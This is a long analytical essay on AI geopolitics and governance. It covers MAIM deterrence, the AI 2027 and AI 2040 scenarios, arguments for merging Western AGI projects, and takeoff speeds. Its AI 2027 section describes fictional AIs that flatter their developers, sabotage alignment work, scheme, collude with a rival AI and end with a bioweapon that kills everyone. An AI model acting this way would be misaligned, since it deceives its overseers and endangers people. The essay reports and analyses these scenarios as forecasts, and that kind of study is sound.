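The same American nuclear threat could also protect American data centres. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review allowed for a nuclear response to a severe cyberattack, so a Chinese government planning sabotage would risk nuclear war. It might prefer to accept the risks of American superintelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja use the threat to show that vague deterrence works, but if it does, it may deter the sabotage on which their own strategy depends. They point out that saboteurs can act anonymously, but a victim with one obvious rival would probably guess who was responsible.

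An attack also has to stop the project for long enough. Mazarr, one of the RAND critics, says in a later essay, *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, that neither the US nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja think far less would be enough. In September 2025 they wrote that frontier data centres are too large and hot to hide easily underground, that most labs have lax security, and that a powerful state could block the fragile chip supply chain for months or years.

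The two estimates partly concern different tasks, since wrecking a whole industry takes far more than spoiling one training run. But training can move to another site and a victim can rebuild, so the attacker might have to strike repeatedly while the victim improves its defences. *Against racing to AGI (2025)*, which favours deterrence over racing, warns that if projects become resistant to cyberattack and covert sabotage, only the threat of ballistic strikes will remain, which would be dangerously unstable.

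The threat is also less mutual than the name suggests, because a country with a weak AI programme would have little for others to sabotage in return. Hendrycks and Khoja acknowledge that such a country, Russia for example, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals or stealing their models.

### Resilience as an alternative

In the RAND commentary, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side watches the other for a moment that nobody can identify. Mazarr later proposed Resilient Equilibrium, which is close to the reverse of MAIM. The US and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. Each would gather as much intelligence as it could, keep investing to avoid falling far behind, and protect its society and its data centres by hardening, hiding and dispersing them. He argues that nuclear peace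 depended on each side's weapons surviving an attack, and that a doctrine built on striking first reverses this principle.

Another of the RAND critics co-wrote *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), which also aims to prevent war by making the AI industry more resilient. It draws on the developments that steadied the nuclear rivalry during the Cold War.

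Hardened and scattered data centres would make a surprise attack less tempting, but they would also remove the threat of sabotage that MAIM relies on to restrain a reckless rival. If another country began a recursion and was about to lose control of it, nobody could easily stop it. Mazarr can accept this because he expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps, unevenly across fields, and expects loss-of-control incidents to be serious but separate dangers that a prepared society can absorb. If he is wrong, his strategy could keep the peace but fail to prevent a fatal mistake.

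### If the last stage is fast or hidden

Deterrence needs enough time between the first clear sign of a recursion and the arrival of superintelligence. Suppose intelligence agencies take three months to recognise a recursion, and a government takes two more to move from protests to a serious cyberattack. The attack would come seven months before the end of a year-long recursion, but too late to stop one that lasts four months. Abecassis argued that a recursion might take only days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put it at months to years, and that if waiting for a recursion proves too late, states could use inspections to enforce an earlier red line.

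An earlier line would help only if states had agreed on it and could check it before the danger began. Without that, a fast final stage would force the state that fears being overtaken to strike on weak evidence, perhaps when a rival buys chips or builds a data centre that might be for ordinary use. The state that is ahead would have a reason to hide its work and finish quickly, because it could then block any attack. Arnold describes a spiral in which each government decides to attack first because it expects its rival to attack if it looks close to success. A hidden final stage would create the same incentives even if it lasted a year, since a government that can't see the recursion can't use the extra months.

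A developer that expects sabotage next month also has little reason to spend this month testing its system for safety. MAIM would then increase the risk it was meant to reduce, in several countries at once.

Very slow progress weakens the strategy in another way, because states have little reason to start a war over AI if Mazarr is right that no single moment will offer the chance of dominance. He says Chinese experts mostly see the competition as gradual and do not expect a sudden strategic defeat. Hendrycks and Khoja, by contrast, assume that Chinese analysts are as alert as American ones to the possibility of a decisive recursion. One defender of MAIM conceded, in a comment on Wildeford and Delaney's article, that states have less incentive to sabotage one another if the gap between them is sure to stay small.

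MAIM therefore works best if a recursion would be fast enough to give one country dominance but slow and visible enough for another to stop it. The strategy depends mainly on this assumption. If the recursion is shorter or better hidden, a threat made while it is under way would come too late or push the leader to hurry. The case for keeping several states in balance by threat then becomes a case for verified limits agreed in advance.

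## AI 2027 and AI 2040: two scenarios by one group

*AI 2040: Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, centres on verified limits agreed in advance. Fifteen months earlier, four of its six authors helped write *AI 2027*, a forecast in which no such limits arrive in time. In one ending, a misaligned AI kills everyone, and in the other, a small committee gains control of superintelligence. The group therefore wants power to be spread out, although it expects power to become concentrated.

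### The race in *AI 2027*

AI 2027 follows OpenBrain, a fictional company that stands for whichever American company is ahead in AI. In mid-2026 its main Chinese rival, DeepCent, is about six months behind, and the Chinese government starts to merge the country's AI research around it. Chinese spies steal OpenBrain's latest model in February 2027. By August DeepCent is only two months behind.

Two months matter a great deal in AI 2027 because AI systems do most of the research. AI 2027 uses a multiplier for how many times faster a company improves its algorithms than it would without AI. OpenBrain's multiplier rises from 1.5 in early 2026 to 3 in January 2027, 10 in June and about 50 in September, when the company makes a year's worth of ordinary progress every week. In August, OpenBrain's multiplier is 25 and DeepCent's is 10, so DeepCent would need five months to do what OpenBrain does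 in two. The main limit is computing power for experiments. OpenBrain has 20% of the world's supply and DeepCent has 10%.

Misalignment develops over the same months. Agent-2, OpenBrain's January 2027 model, mostly shares its developers' aims but flatters them. Agent-3, in March, is honest only about things its trainers can check. Agent-4, in September, has its own goals and schemes against the company. Nobody chose those goals. They arose because training mostly rewarded success at difficult tasks, and outside a narrow area the trainers could not tell honest claims from ones that only looked honest.

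OpenBrain's researchers then notice that Agent-4 does better on some alignment tasks when they add random noise to it, as if it had been using part of its ability to sabotage the work. Tools that read its internal activity also pick up thoughts about deception, but these tools are known to raise false alarms. Someone leaks the evidence, and the White House sets up an Oversight Committee of company leaders and government officials. The committee must decide whether to stop using Agent-4, with China two months behind.

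### Two endings from one vote

In the race ending, OpenBrain carries on, and Agent-4 designs a successor loyal to Agent-4. By November DeepCent is three months behind. Evidence of misalignment scares the Chinese leader, who offers unprecedented concessions in return for a pause. OpenBrain's leaders ask the President "Why stop when we are winning?", and he agrees. The American and Chinese AIs later propose a peace treaty under which both countries replace them with a single new system. Humans welcome the treaty, but the new system serves the goals of the two AIs that designed it. It eventually kills everyone with a bioweapon.

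In the slowdown ending, the committee votes 6–4 to stop and reassess. OpenBrain cuts the shared memory that lets copies of Agent-4 coordinate, and brings in outside researchers. They question isolated copies about their past work, catch them contradicting one another, and shut Agent-4 down. Its replacement, Safer-1, speeds up research 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4, and reasons in English that people can read. Safer-1 is still misaligned, but it can't plot without its overseers noticing. Researchers study Safer-1's reasoning to see which training methods produce the goals they want, and its successor is aligned.

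OpenBrain loses its lead as a result, and by December 2027 the US and China have equally capable AI. But the President has closed the AGI projects of five other American companies and had them sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain, which raises OpenBrain's share of the world's supply from 20% to 50%. OpenBrain now has five times as much computing power as DeepCent, and American cyberattacks slow China's progress by 40%. The US gets ahead again and has superintelligence by April 2028.

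At the moment of the vote, both endings have the same number of projects, the same lead and the same evidence against Agent-4. In the good ending, six people choose to use the lead for alignment. If two of them had voted the other way, the race would have continued. The good ending also needs alignment research to succeed in about three months, and the authors admit that their technical assumptions were optimistic. They found this ending harder to write than the other because they were trying to reach a good outcome from a difficult starting point.

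China's AI is misaligned in both endings of AI 2027. In the race ending the American AI is misaligned too, so the two make a deal at humanity's expense. In the slowdown ending the American AI is aligned and more powerful, so it can offer the Chinese AI some resources in space in return for its cooperation. The second project therefore does not protect people in the race ending. Both companies are under the same pressure and neither knows how to align its system, so their failures are not independent.

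### Who holds power after the good ending

The slowdown ending saves humanity by concentrating power in the US. After the merger, the Oversight Committee has five to ten technology executives and five to ten officials, including the President. All of them must approve any change to the document that sets out the AI's goals. Members can read the logs of each other's conversations with the AI, so nobody can secretly ask it how to outmanoeuvre the rest. In the 2028 election, the committee gives both main parties equal access to the AI. The opposition candidate argues that Congress should control it instead.

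The authors do not think this arrangement can last. Once people understood how much power the committee had, they would demand it back, and the committee would have to give it up or use the AI to end democracy. Members who prefer to share power might go to the press or to Congress, and a divided committee could not easily turn its AIs against Congress. But ambitious members might remove their opponents first, and others might fear that losing power would expose past crimes. The authors consider both outcomes plausible, though their short summary of the scenario labels this ending a takeover by the committee.

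The group also says it would not recommend the path that leads there, although it thinks slowing down was the better choice at the vote. It describes this path as a way to muddle through that depends on luck and on "virtuous people winning power struggles", and adds that Anthropic and OpenAI seem to be aiming for something like it.

### How Plan A would work

*AI 2040* begins from a similar race but gives the American government much better judgement. By default superintelligence would arrive in 2030, somewhat later than in the earlier story. AI dominates the 2028 presidential election, and the next administration makes a deal with China. Scott Alexander, the blogger who helped write both scenarios, explains the deal in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). Neither government has to trust the other, because each can check what the other is doing:

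1. The two governments take joint control of new AI chips. Only a few companies design them and only a few factories make them, and all are in the US, China or places that depend heavily on one of the two.
2. They find the chips that already exist. The largest data centres are hard to hide, and customer records show where most other chips went. The group estimates that this would locate 98.5% of them.
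3. They move those chips into licensed data centres, where each country's auditors can inspect the other's work. The monitoring equipment would take a year or two to develop.

Existing companies in both countries then keep training and selling AI, but under a capability limit that the two governments raise at the same rate. Everyone in the world gets access to the resulting systems, and companies must publish their research. Other countries can join in return for data centres and a share of the wealth. Boaz Barak, who warned against measures that reduce competition among AI providers, particularly liked this combination of openness and wide access.

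In the mid-2030s both countries pause when AI reaches roughly the level of the best human experts. Developers don't assume these systems are aligned, so they keep them in heavily guarded data centres, where AIs from other companies and countries watch them and report anything suspicious to people. Having several developers helps because, as Drexler argued, systems that differ from one another are less likely to collude. The systems then work on alignment until, around 2040, people trust their successors enough to develop superintelligence.

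The plan has to balance the two countries' economies as well as their AI. If the American economy grew by 150% a year and China's by 100%, the ratio of the American economy to China's would increase about ninefold in ten years. The United States could then dominate China even if the two had equally good AI. The governments therefore confine the fastest AI-driven growth to special zones that both monitor.

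Near the end, people give aligned AIs the final say over a few dangerous decisions, such as launching nuclear weapons, while elected leaders and other governments continue to make ordinary policy. For example, the AIs could refuse to help with a coup. If the AIs of different countries coordinated closely on this, they would almost be what Bostrom called a singleton, though one formed by agreement after a decade of shared power.

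### Why the plan doesn't go slower

The group worries about delay because it expects the agreement to weaken over time. Alexander points out that the US and Russia kept nuclear arms treaties going for decades, but that Russia suspended the last one in 2023 and it expired in 2026. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years before the US left.

Hidden chips are another reason. If computing power were the only limit, a secret project with 1.5% of a country's chips would need 67 years to do what all the chips could do in one. The group estimates that it would take much less time, though still more than a decade, and open research would help such a project. Better chips and algorithms would also make dangerous AI cheaper to train, so inspectors would eventually have to look for small computers instead of enormous data centres. Meanwhile, people would remain exposed to pandemics, nuclear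 war and other dangers that advanced AI might reduce.

The group sets out four other plans. They differ mainly in how much governments are willing to do.

| Plan | What happens | What governments must accept |
|---|---|---|
| A | The US and China slow down together | Inspection by a rival, and rough equality with it |
| B | The US sabotages rival projects to gain time | The risk of war |
| C | The leader spends its lead on safety | Losing the lead with no promise from the rival |
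| D | Everyone races to superintelligence | No new restrictions |
| S | Everyone stops | Giving up more advanced AI for a long time |

Plan C is roughly the slowdown ending of *AI 2027* with slightly more awareness of the danger. The group has some sympathy for Plan S but thinks it would be unstable and win less support. Plan A is the only plan that deliberately keeps several companies and countries near the frontier.

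### Why the forecast and the recommendation differ

The main difference between the scenarios is whether Washington will make a deal. China wants one in both. In *AI 2027*, diplomats discuss inspections and tamper-resistant monitoring devices for chips, much like the system in Plan A. AI advisers tell both sides that the devices would probably work, but neither government fully trusts them or wants to look as if it is giving in, so they do nothing. Plan A assumes that the American government makes good decisions, while other countries still follow their own interests and cheat when it benefits them.

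The takeoff is slower because of the deal. The authors still think that AI can automate AI research, that a race encourages developers to cut corners, that nobody yet knows how to align superintelligence, and that anyone who controls it can take over. These beliefs explain the forecast of concentration, because companies and governments in a race merge projects and use up their lead. They also explain the recommendation, because a deal would remove the main reason to merge. According to Rodriguez and Cox's summary of an interview with Kokotajlo, one of his aims is to keep unprecedented power out of a few hands.

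The group's verdict therefore depends on whether an agreement is feasible. If either government refuses, Plan A is impossible, and an American lead becomes valuable again because it gives more time to work on alignment. This reading fits the group's own low estimate of the plan's chances, which means it hopes for a diffuse world but does not expect one.

The deal's drawbacks are hard to justify unless alignment is hard enough to need the deal and easy enough to finish before it falls apart. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) makes this point in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* while discussing a critic's objection. If alignment took fifty years, for example, the agreement would probably fall apart first.

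### Whether a decade is enough

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute called Plan A the best concrete vision of a positive future he had seen, but he doubts it would work. He expects people who use AI systems to work on alignment to settle on wrong answers. He thinks the honest conclusion would probably be that nobody should build superintelligence with anything like current methods, and that people would be unlikely to accept that conclusion. But the attempt might produce enough evidence to persuade world leaders to switch to Plan S, which he thinks has a chance.

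His argument makes the pause in the mid-2030s crucial. If developers can still stop then, Plan A works as a route to a halt. If the economy already depends on ever better AI, stopping might be harder than it would have been at the beginning. The authors reply that a deal with visible benefits is more likely to last. Those benefits give leaders a reason to keep the deal, but they could also give voters a reason to oppose a halt.

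Tom Davidson raised a different problem, which he compares to dry tinder. While the two countries hold AI back, they keep building chips. If the stock doubled every year for eight years, it would end up 256 times as large. If the deal then collapsed and computing power were the only limit, research that took a year at the start could take less than a day and a half. The plan adds to this problem by steering companies towards progress from larger training runs, which need more chips. It does so because inspectors can count chips but can't easily stop an idea from spreading. Open research would also leave many companies close to the frontier when the limits disappeared.

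The authors' reply is that the threat of mutual destruction would deter violations. A few governments would each be able to wipe out much of the world's AI computing power, including their own, if another broke the agreement. Hendrycks and his colleagues instead propose sabotage aimed at a rival's project. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, thinks the mutual threat is better than arrangements that let a few actors cut off whomever they dislike while exempting themselves. But the threat has to be believable, and a government that expected to win quickly after the agreement collapsed might hope to strike first or hide its chips beforehand.

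Richard Ngo, who helped improve the plan, called the result selective optimism. Because some parts are hopeful and others realistic, he finds it hard to tell which to aim for. He would also like a slower handover to AI, and would remove the dates so that readers don't fixate on 2040. Larsen replied that a supplement separates the aspirations from the predictions. Mowshowitz agrees about the handover but thinks a story without dates would be too vague to criticise. Ngo's complaint is fair for anyone estimating the odds, since the plan could fail at every point where it assumes the American government chooses wisely.

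### Defence, and doubts about superintelligence

Buterin wants faster work on secure hardware, pandemic protection and other defensive technology, which he thinks is worthwhile whether or not superintelligence is near. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, people have nothing that stops the bioweapon. Better defences might have saved them, but only if a misaligned AI did not design or run those defences, and in that ending the AI has spent years inside the government and the armed forces. Mowshowitz agrees that defensive work is useful but doubts it would be enough against superintelligence.

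Buterin doesn't know whether superintelligence is coming soon. He would oppose Plan A if he were confident that AI was a normal technology, and would be closer to supporting it if he were confident that superintelligence would arrive in 2030. He suggests that both camps agree in advance on events that would make a slowdown more acceptable, such as unemployment above 25%. Mowshowitz likes the idea but asks who would make such a promise and why anyone would keep it, since people have already rushed past several supposed red lines.

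Others reject the premise. The journalist Timothy Lee finds the whole scenario implausible because he doesn't think superintelligence would be nearly all-powerful. The technology writer Ramez Naam argues that steep diminishing returns make an intelligence explosion from software alone improbable, and that controls on computing power would violate the spirit of American protections for speech and privacy. Mowshowitz replies that the takeoffs in both scenarios also involve much more hardware, but he accepts that anyone who doubts superintelligence should oppose the plan.

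Naam's other charge, that Plan A would be authoritarian, doesn't depend on this. Alexander answers a common version of it in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, published on Astral Codex Ten. He recalls a Washington insider who complained that technology people responded to ordinary regulation by claiming that only a world dictatorship could enforce it. Plan A mainly regulates large data centres and chip suppliers, but it would also need wider monitoring if small machines became capable of training dangerous AI. Its authors give this as one reason for not waiting too long.

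Maxwell Tabarrok objects that a pause in 2023 would have taught researchers little about how to make the AI of 2026 safe. He also expects companies to work on alignment because customers want it. Larsen replies that the plan lets developers scale quickly to expert-level AI and pauses only then, when they would have the relevant systems to study. His reply addresses the objection about pausing too early, but not the argument that customer demand will lead companies to do enough alignment work.

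### What Washington and Beijing would have to accept

Alexander thinks China would sign because it is losing the race, so an enforced tie would be in its favour. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that this benefit to China would probably make the deal unacceptable to Washington, because Chinese companies would get American algorithms and time to catch up. If the deal preserved a decisive American advantage, Beijing would see it as containment. Better inspection would not help, because the dispute is about how much power each country should have. Mowshowitz replies that agreements often look impossible until leaders have a strong enough reason to sign them, and that both countries have much to gain.

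Fear of misalignment could provide that reason, and it would also make leaders easier to deter. Friedman's objection is therefore strongest when American leaders believe their lead is safe and useful.

A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement questioned whether advanced AI would stay spread among companies. If politicians became convinced that superintelligence was near and dangerous, the reader argued, the US government would probably take over the AI companies, since it has legal powers to do so and the companies are unpopular. In *AI 2027*, a president uses such powers to close five AGI projects. A deal between two national projects could keep the same inspections and limits, but it would lose much of the diffusion that distinguishes Plan A from a race.

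Talks between the two governments would therefore be only weak evidence that the plan is feasible. A channel for reporting AI accidents, for example, would show that both sides see some shared danger, but not whether American officials would let Chinese auditors into US data centres, or whether either side would stop at an agreed limit while it thought it was ahead.

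## The case for keeping several projects

If the US government took over the country's AI companies, Plan A would lose most of its intended diffusion. In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?*, Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of Forethought ask whether such centralisation would be a good idea. They define it as merging the western (mostly American) projects or shutting down all but the leader. Their paper compares one project with several on race dynamics, power concentration and information security.

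### Racing at home and abroad

Forethought thinks that merging western companies into a single project to end the race between them might bring only a small gain. Teams inside one project can still race each other, regulators could restrain several companies without merging them, and competition also gives companies some reasons to make their systems safer.

The effect on the race with China is harder to predict, partly because speeding up the leader can reduce racing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the US would reach human-level AI in month 24 and China in month 30, and that American developers want eight months of safety work before going further. With only a six-month lead, they would probably cut that work short. If pooling every American chip in one project brought the US to human-level AI in month 20, the lead would be ten months, and the developers could finish the work and still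 be ahead. The US could then move more slowly between human-level AI and superintelligence, when Hadshar and Davidson think safety work is especially valuable.

Merging projects helps only if it lengthens the lead over China, and China might merge its own projects in response. If both sides then reached human-level AI four months sooner, the lead would still be six months, and everyone would have four fewer months to prepare. A merged project might also be more bureaucratic and less inventive, and China might try to slow it down, for example by blockading Taiwan. A government that had merged its companies to beat China could find it politically hard to pause, however long its lead. Forethought says the overall effect is unclear, but guesses that the race with China would intensify.

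One reader argued that a merger's slowness should count in its favour, because it would give people more time to solve alignment. The reader cited nuclear fusion as a case where centralisation slowed progress: many teams learned quickly in the 1960s, and progress slowed once a single approach won most of the funding. Another reader suspected that fusion became centralised because it was hard. Hadshar and Davidson don't want a slowdown that also makes developers less competent, since a badly run project could waste the extra time.

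### A monopoly next to the government

A merged project would have more resources than any of the companies it replaced, and no western rival with the expertise and motive to expose its misconduct. It would be under less pressure to sell its best systems, so everyone else would have weaker AI. It would also be closer to the government, because a president with limited time can work more closely with one project than with five. Forethought worries that these changes would leave fewer people with a say in the future and make a coup easier.

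The law could limit the damage by making the project share its models with other companies and by stopping it from lobbying, advertising or investing in the media. But a monopoly would share its models only because a rule required it, whereas competing companies share theirs to keep customers. Hadshar and Davidson ask what would stop the project from ignoring the rules once it had enormous power. They are confident that a merger would concentrate power, but not about how much, since power might become concentrated even with several projects.

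Forethought doesn't accept that a merger is inevitable, which some people give as a reason to start early and do it well. Rising training costs will reduce the number of developers, but if AGI brings in more than twice what it costs to train, a second developer can still cover its costs. Governments can also get involved through contracts instead of ownership.

A runaway leader would be harder to deal with, because it could gain all the power without any merger. Hadshar and Davidson would have governments oversee the leader closely and make it sell its rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power used for its best one. This is their answer to the claim, implied by Bostrom's argument, that governments can't choose how many winners there will be. However, every sale would create another place from which the weights could be stolen.

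### Guarding the weights

A single project would have fewer systems to secure, more money to secure them, and the government's best protection. But it would also be a more attractive target, and foreign governments might attack it earlier, before its defences were ready. It could even be easier to infiltrate if government funding gave it more staff than the projects it replaced. Hadshar gives the example of a national project with 1,000 staff replacing three companies with 100 each.

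A reader used numbers to illustrate the case for merging. If hackers have a 50% chance of stealing one project's model, they might have only a 33% chance against each of three companies, because they have to split their effort. But their chance of stealing at least one model is then 1 − 0.67³, or about 70%. Hadshar replied that each project only has to be secure enough, and that she expected the US government could protect between two and five projects against hackers working for states. If she is right, the reader's 33% is much too high.

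Forethought concludes that a merger would make theft harder but give thieves more reason to try. A merger would probably do more to keep dangerous models from terrorists and weaker states than from China, which has the resources and motive to keep trying.

### A verdict that depends on the government

Hadshar and Davidson guess that a merger would do net harm because they think the extra concentration of power would outweigh any reduction in other risks, but they call the overall effect "very unclear". They also think that how well either arrangement is run matters more than which one governments choose. Either could be much better than the other, depending on whether a single project is accountable and whether separate companies are well regulated.

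A US government that could run a single AI project well could probably also regulate several well, because both require competence. This weakens the argument that projects should merge because regulation will fail, since a government that can't regulate five companies may not run one project well either. Forethought therefore recommends work that helps in both cases, such as better information security and ways to prevent developers from building secret loyalties into AI systems.

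### Whether the verdict underrates AI takeover

Several readers objected that Hadshar and Davidson care so much about concentrated power only because they think an AI takeover is unlikely. These readers argued that if a takeover were likely, it would hardly matter who was in charge. Hadshar replied that even from the viewpoint of someone much more worried about takeover, a merger would not be clearly good, because it might intensify the race with China.

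Forethought has not modelled the trade-off and doesn't say how large a cut in the risk of AI takeover would change the verdict. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the risk of takeover is 8%, that a merger would add two percentage points to the risk of a permanent dictatorship, and that the two outcomes are equally bad. Merging is worthwhile if it removes more than a quarter of the takeover risk. If the takeover risk is 40%, merging only has to remove more than a twentieth of it. This assumes that a merger makes takeover less likely. If China responds to the merger by speeding up so much that takeover becomes more likely, a higher estimate of the risk makes merging look worse.

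Another reader gave a reason to expect a large cut. Each new project adds its own chance of misalignment, as in Yudkowsky's argument for stopping later projects. If each project independently has a 5% chance of being misaligned, the chance that at least one is misaligned is about 10% with two projects and about 26% with six.

Davidson replied that one good project might also save the others by sharing a solution to alignment, or by showing by experiment that standard training produces AI systems that seek power, which would push every developer to be more careful. The reader doubted that companies would give valuable research to their competitors. Hadshar added that more projects mean more attempts at alignment, and that she was more worried about a misaligned system with no equals than about one surrounded by powerful aligned systems.

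This argument depends heavily on the number of projects. Suppose a lone project's failure always ends in disaster, while other projects can sometimes contain a failure. If each project has the same 5% chance of failing, two projects are as safe as one when containment works about half the time, but six are as safe as one only when it works about 81% of the time. Davidson's later view fits this pattern. He became a little less hopeful about consumer pressure because he agreed with a reader that companies had released models that lied blatantly and that customers had used them anyway. He still thought two projects were probably better than one, but he also thought two were probably better than six.

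### Centralising only pre-training

Forethought suggests a compromise, a limited central project that would do only safety testing and pre-training, the first and largest stage of training. No other Western project could increase the computing power used in pre-training, so Western companies would have no reason to rush that stage. The law would leave sales to private companies, so the project couldn't charge monopoly prices or use its profits to influence politics.

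The plan has two weaknesses. The more companies can improve a model after pre-training, the more the race moves to that stage. The central project would also need to turn its models into automated AI researchers to test how dangerous they are. It would then have the capability that matters most in an intelligence explosion, even if it never sold anything. Outsiders would have to make sure it used those researchers only for testing.

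### Defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin's case for keeping AI development spread out depends on developing technologies that make it easier to protect people than to harm them. In *My techno-optimism* (2023), he proposed "d/acc", in which the d can stand for defensive, decentralised or differential. It calls for speeding up these protective technologies and favouring defences that work without a central authority. His examples include better air filtering against pandemics, software that developers can mathematically prove to be secure, and local energy sources.

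Buterin agrees with Drexler that defences should come before dangerous AI, but Drexler's security services would watch the whole world, giving great power to whoever ran them. Clean air and a local power supply make a town safer without surveillance, but a superintelligence could look for whatever the defenders had missed.

Buterin's position would change if attackers gained such an advantage over defenders that a small group or a single misaligned system could cause a catastrophe that no affordable defence would stop. Each additional project would then add to the danger. But he would first try to slow all the projects down rather than merge them. In *d/acc: one year later* (2025), he wrote that if legal liability for AI harms weren't enough, he would want a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two. Large AI chips would need weekly permission from several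 international bodies, and the permission would cover all of the chips or none. He would support a single project only if he also believed that a general pause was impossible.

### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, doubt there will be a sudden moment to prepare for. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity, which took decades to transform factories because owners had to redesign buildings and working methods around it. They expect AI to spread about as slowly because companies and public institutions change slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous. They think people will have time to learn to control AI systems through ordinary methods such as auditing, monitoring and limits on what a system can access.

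Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience to nonproliferation. Nonproliferation would require governments to keep powerful AI in a few hands, which they think is hard to enforce because the knowledge spreads and training gets cheaper. It would also concentrate power and create single points of failure. Resilience means making society better at withstanding and recovering from harm, often with defences outside the AI itself. To stop AI-written phishing emails, for example, they would rely on email filters and browser protections, because a model often lacks the context to distinguish a phishing email from a legitimate one.

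The evidence about slow adoption is more convincing for places like hospitals and courts than for AI companies, which can use a new model the day they finish training it. Amodei's observation that models now write most of the code at major AI companies suggests adoption there has been quick. If AI research speeds up inside a few companies, a dangerous system could exist long before the rest of the economy has adopted its predecessors.

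A takeoff that happened mostly inside AI companies would therefore remove the time their argument depends on. That alone would not make them support a single project, because they also think restrictions on who has AI would fail. Reversing their recommendation would require showing both that a dangerous system could arrive suddenly and that governments could keep it from spreading.

### One project with several governments

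Another option is a single developer controlled by several governments. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), by the philosopher William MacAskill, compares a project run by a coalition of democracies with a US-only project, regulated private companies and a UN-led project. He tentatively prefers the coalition. He wants the developer to have at least a temporary monopoly, so that it can pause during an intelligence explosion, but he doesn't want any one country to control the result.

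MacAskill's model is Intelsat, an international organisation that ran communications satellites. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*, its members began negotiating permanent agreements in 1969 to replace their interim ones, and these took effect in 1973. Intelsat later faced competition from national and regional satellite systems and then from fibre-optic cables, and became a private company in 2001. MacAskill's project would also start under an interim treaty, to be replaced no later than 2045.

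The nine founders would be the US, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The US would have 52% of the votes and could make ordinary decisions alone. Major decisions, such as what goals to give the AI and when to release it, would need two thirds of the votes and two thirds of the founders. The US could therefore block a major decision, but would need at least five other founders to pass one. The leaders of every founding country could shut down the data centres, and each country would hold part of the encrypted model weights.

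MacAskill accepts that the project he proposes would bring AGI sooner, because he wants it to pay for training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than would otherwise happen. As in Hadshar and Davidson's paradox, he hopes the resulting lead would let the developers stop when they needed to. He wants to encourage China to join, though he doubts the US would accept it as a founder. If China stayed out, the project could face the same race as a merged American one. He also admits that the US might refuse the shutdown switches, which would leave the other founders with much less protection if the US ignored the votes.

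His preference depends on how much developers would gain from being able to pause. In *An international project to develop AGI*, the Forethought newsletter edition of the note, he says he has become more hesitant about the idea since he first wrote the note. He now thinks it is more likely that an intelligence explosion driven by software alone would be fairly mild, and that ordinary commercial incentives would solve alignment. If he is right on both points, the monopoly's main remaining advantage over regulated private companies would be better security, which he would have to weigh against slower innovation and more concentrated power.

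## How fast AI improves and how long a lead lasts

William MacAskill became less sure that AGI needs a single developer after he came to expect a milder intelligence explosion. Much of the wider disagreement also comes from different expectations about how fast AI will improve, because the number of projects that stay roughly level depends on how long the lead is compared with the takeoff.

### A four-month lead at two speeds

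Suppose the capability of the best AI doubles every four months, and one project is four months ahead of the next. The leader's AI is then twice as capable. Now suppose AI systems take over the research and progress runs ten times faster, so capability doubles every 12 days. If the second project still needs four months to reach the point where the leader is today, the leader will by then have gone through ten more doublings, and its AI will be about 1,000 times as capable (2¹⁰ = 1,024). The lead is four months in both cases. The general rule is

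advantage = 2^(lead ÷ doubling time).

The same calculation applies to a whole takeoff. If superintelligence is 20 doublings beyond human-level AI, takeoff lasts 80 months at the first speed and 8 months at the second. A four-month lead is a twentieth of the slow takeoff and half of the fast one.

The example is too simple in several ways. A leader whose AI is 1,000 times as capable still has to turn that capability into power through weapons, money or influence, and much of this needs factories and people. Research may not run ten times faster either, because AI researchers would still have to wait for experiments to finish on a limited number of chips. Followers also copy the leader, and if copying speeds up tenfold along with research, the second project is only 12 days behind and the leader's AI is again only twice as capable.

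### Continuous takeoff

In *Arguments about fast takeoff*, Christiano calls a takeoff slow if the world economy doubles over some four-year period before it doubles over any one-year period. He thinks people disagree mostly about what happens before anyone builds powerful AGI, and he expects weaker AI to have changed the world radically by then. If he is right, the first project to reach AGI will face companies and armies that already have AI nearly as good. According to Astral Codex Ten, he gives a fast takeoff about a one-third chance.

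Christiano's "slow" takeoff is quick by other standards. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, notes that Bostrom called a takeoff slow if it lasted decades or centuries, moderate if it lasted months or years, and fast if it lasted minutes to days. Suppose human output stays at 100, while AI can do any work a person can and its output triples every year. Four years before AI matches human output, it produces about 1, for a total of 101. Over those four years the total roughly doubles, to 200. In the fifth year AI's output grows from 100 to 300, and the total doubles again, to 400. This counts as slow under Christiano's definition because the four-year doubling comes before the one-year doubling, although AI goes from about 1% of the economy to three quarters of it in five years.

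Tom Davidson of Forethought reached a similar timescale with a model based on computing power. In Astral Codex Ten's summary, AI takes about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them, and becomes significantly superhuman within another year.

The economy may give little warning, though. If takeoff lasts only days, as Yudkowsky thought possible, there is no reason to expect four years of rapid growth first. Even in a slower takeoff, AI systems could become able to seize control before they had much effect on economic output.

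### Dominance after a slow takeoff

Kokotajlo argued in 2019 that continuous AI progress doesn't imply that nobody will dominate. Many people who expect continuous progress draw that conclusion because, in his paraphrase, other projects will always be only slightly less powerful than the leader and will form coalitions against it.

Kokotajlo imagined a takeoff like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. At that speed, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years, depending on the speedup, would be worth about 30 years of progress at the old pace, which in the past has been enough for one nation to dominate others. Aschenbrenner credits the US-led coalition in the Gulf War with a technological lead of roughly the same size. The leading project could keep its lead partly by keeping its discoveries secret. Kokotajlo acknowledged that the argument fails if leaks speed up tenfold or more.

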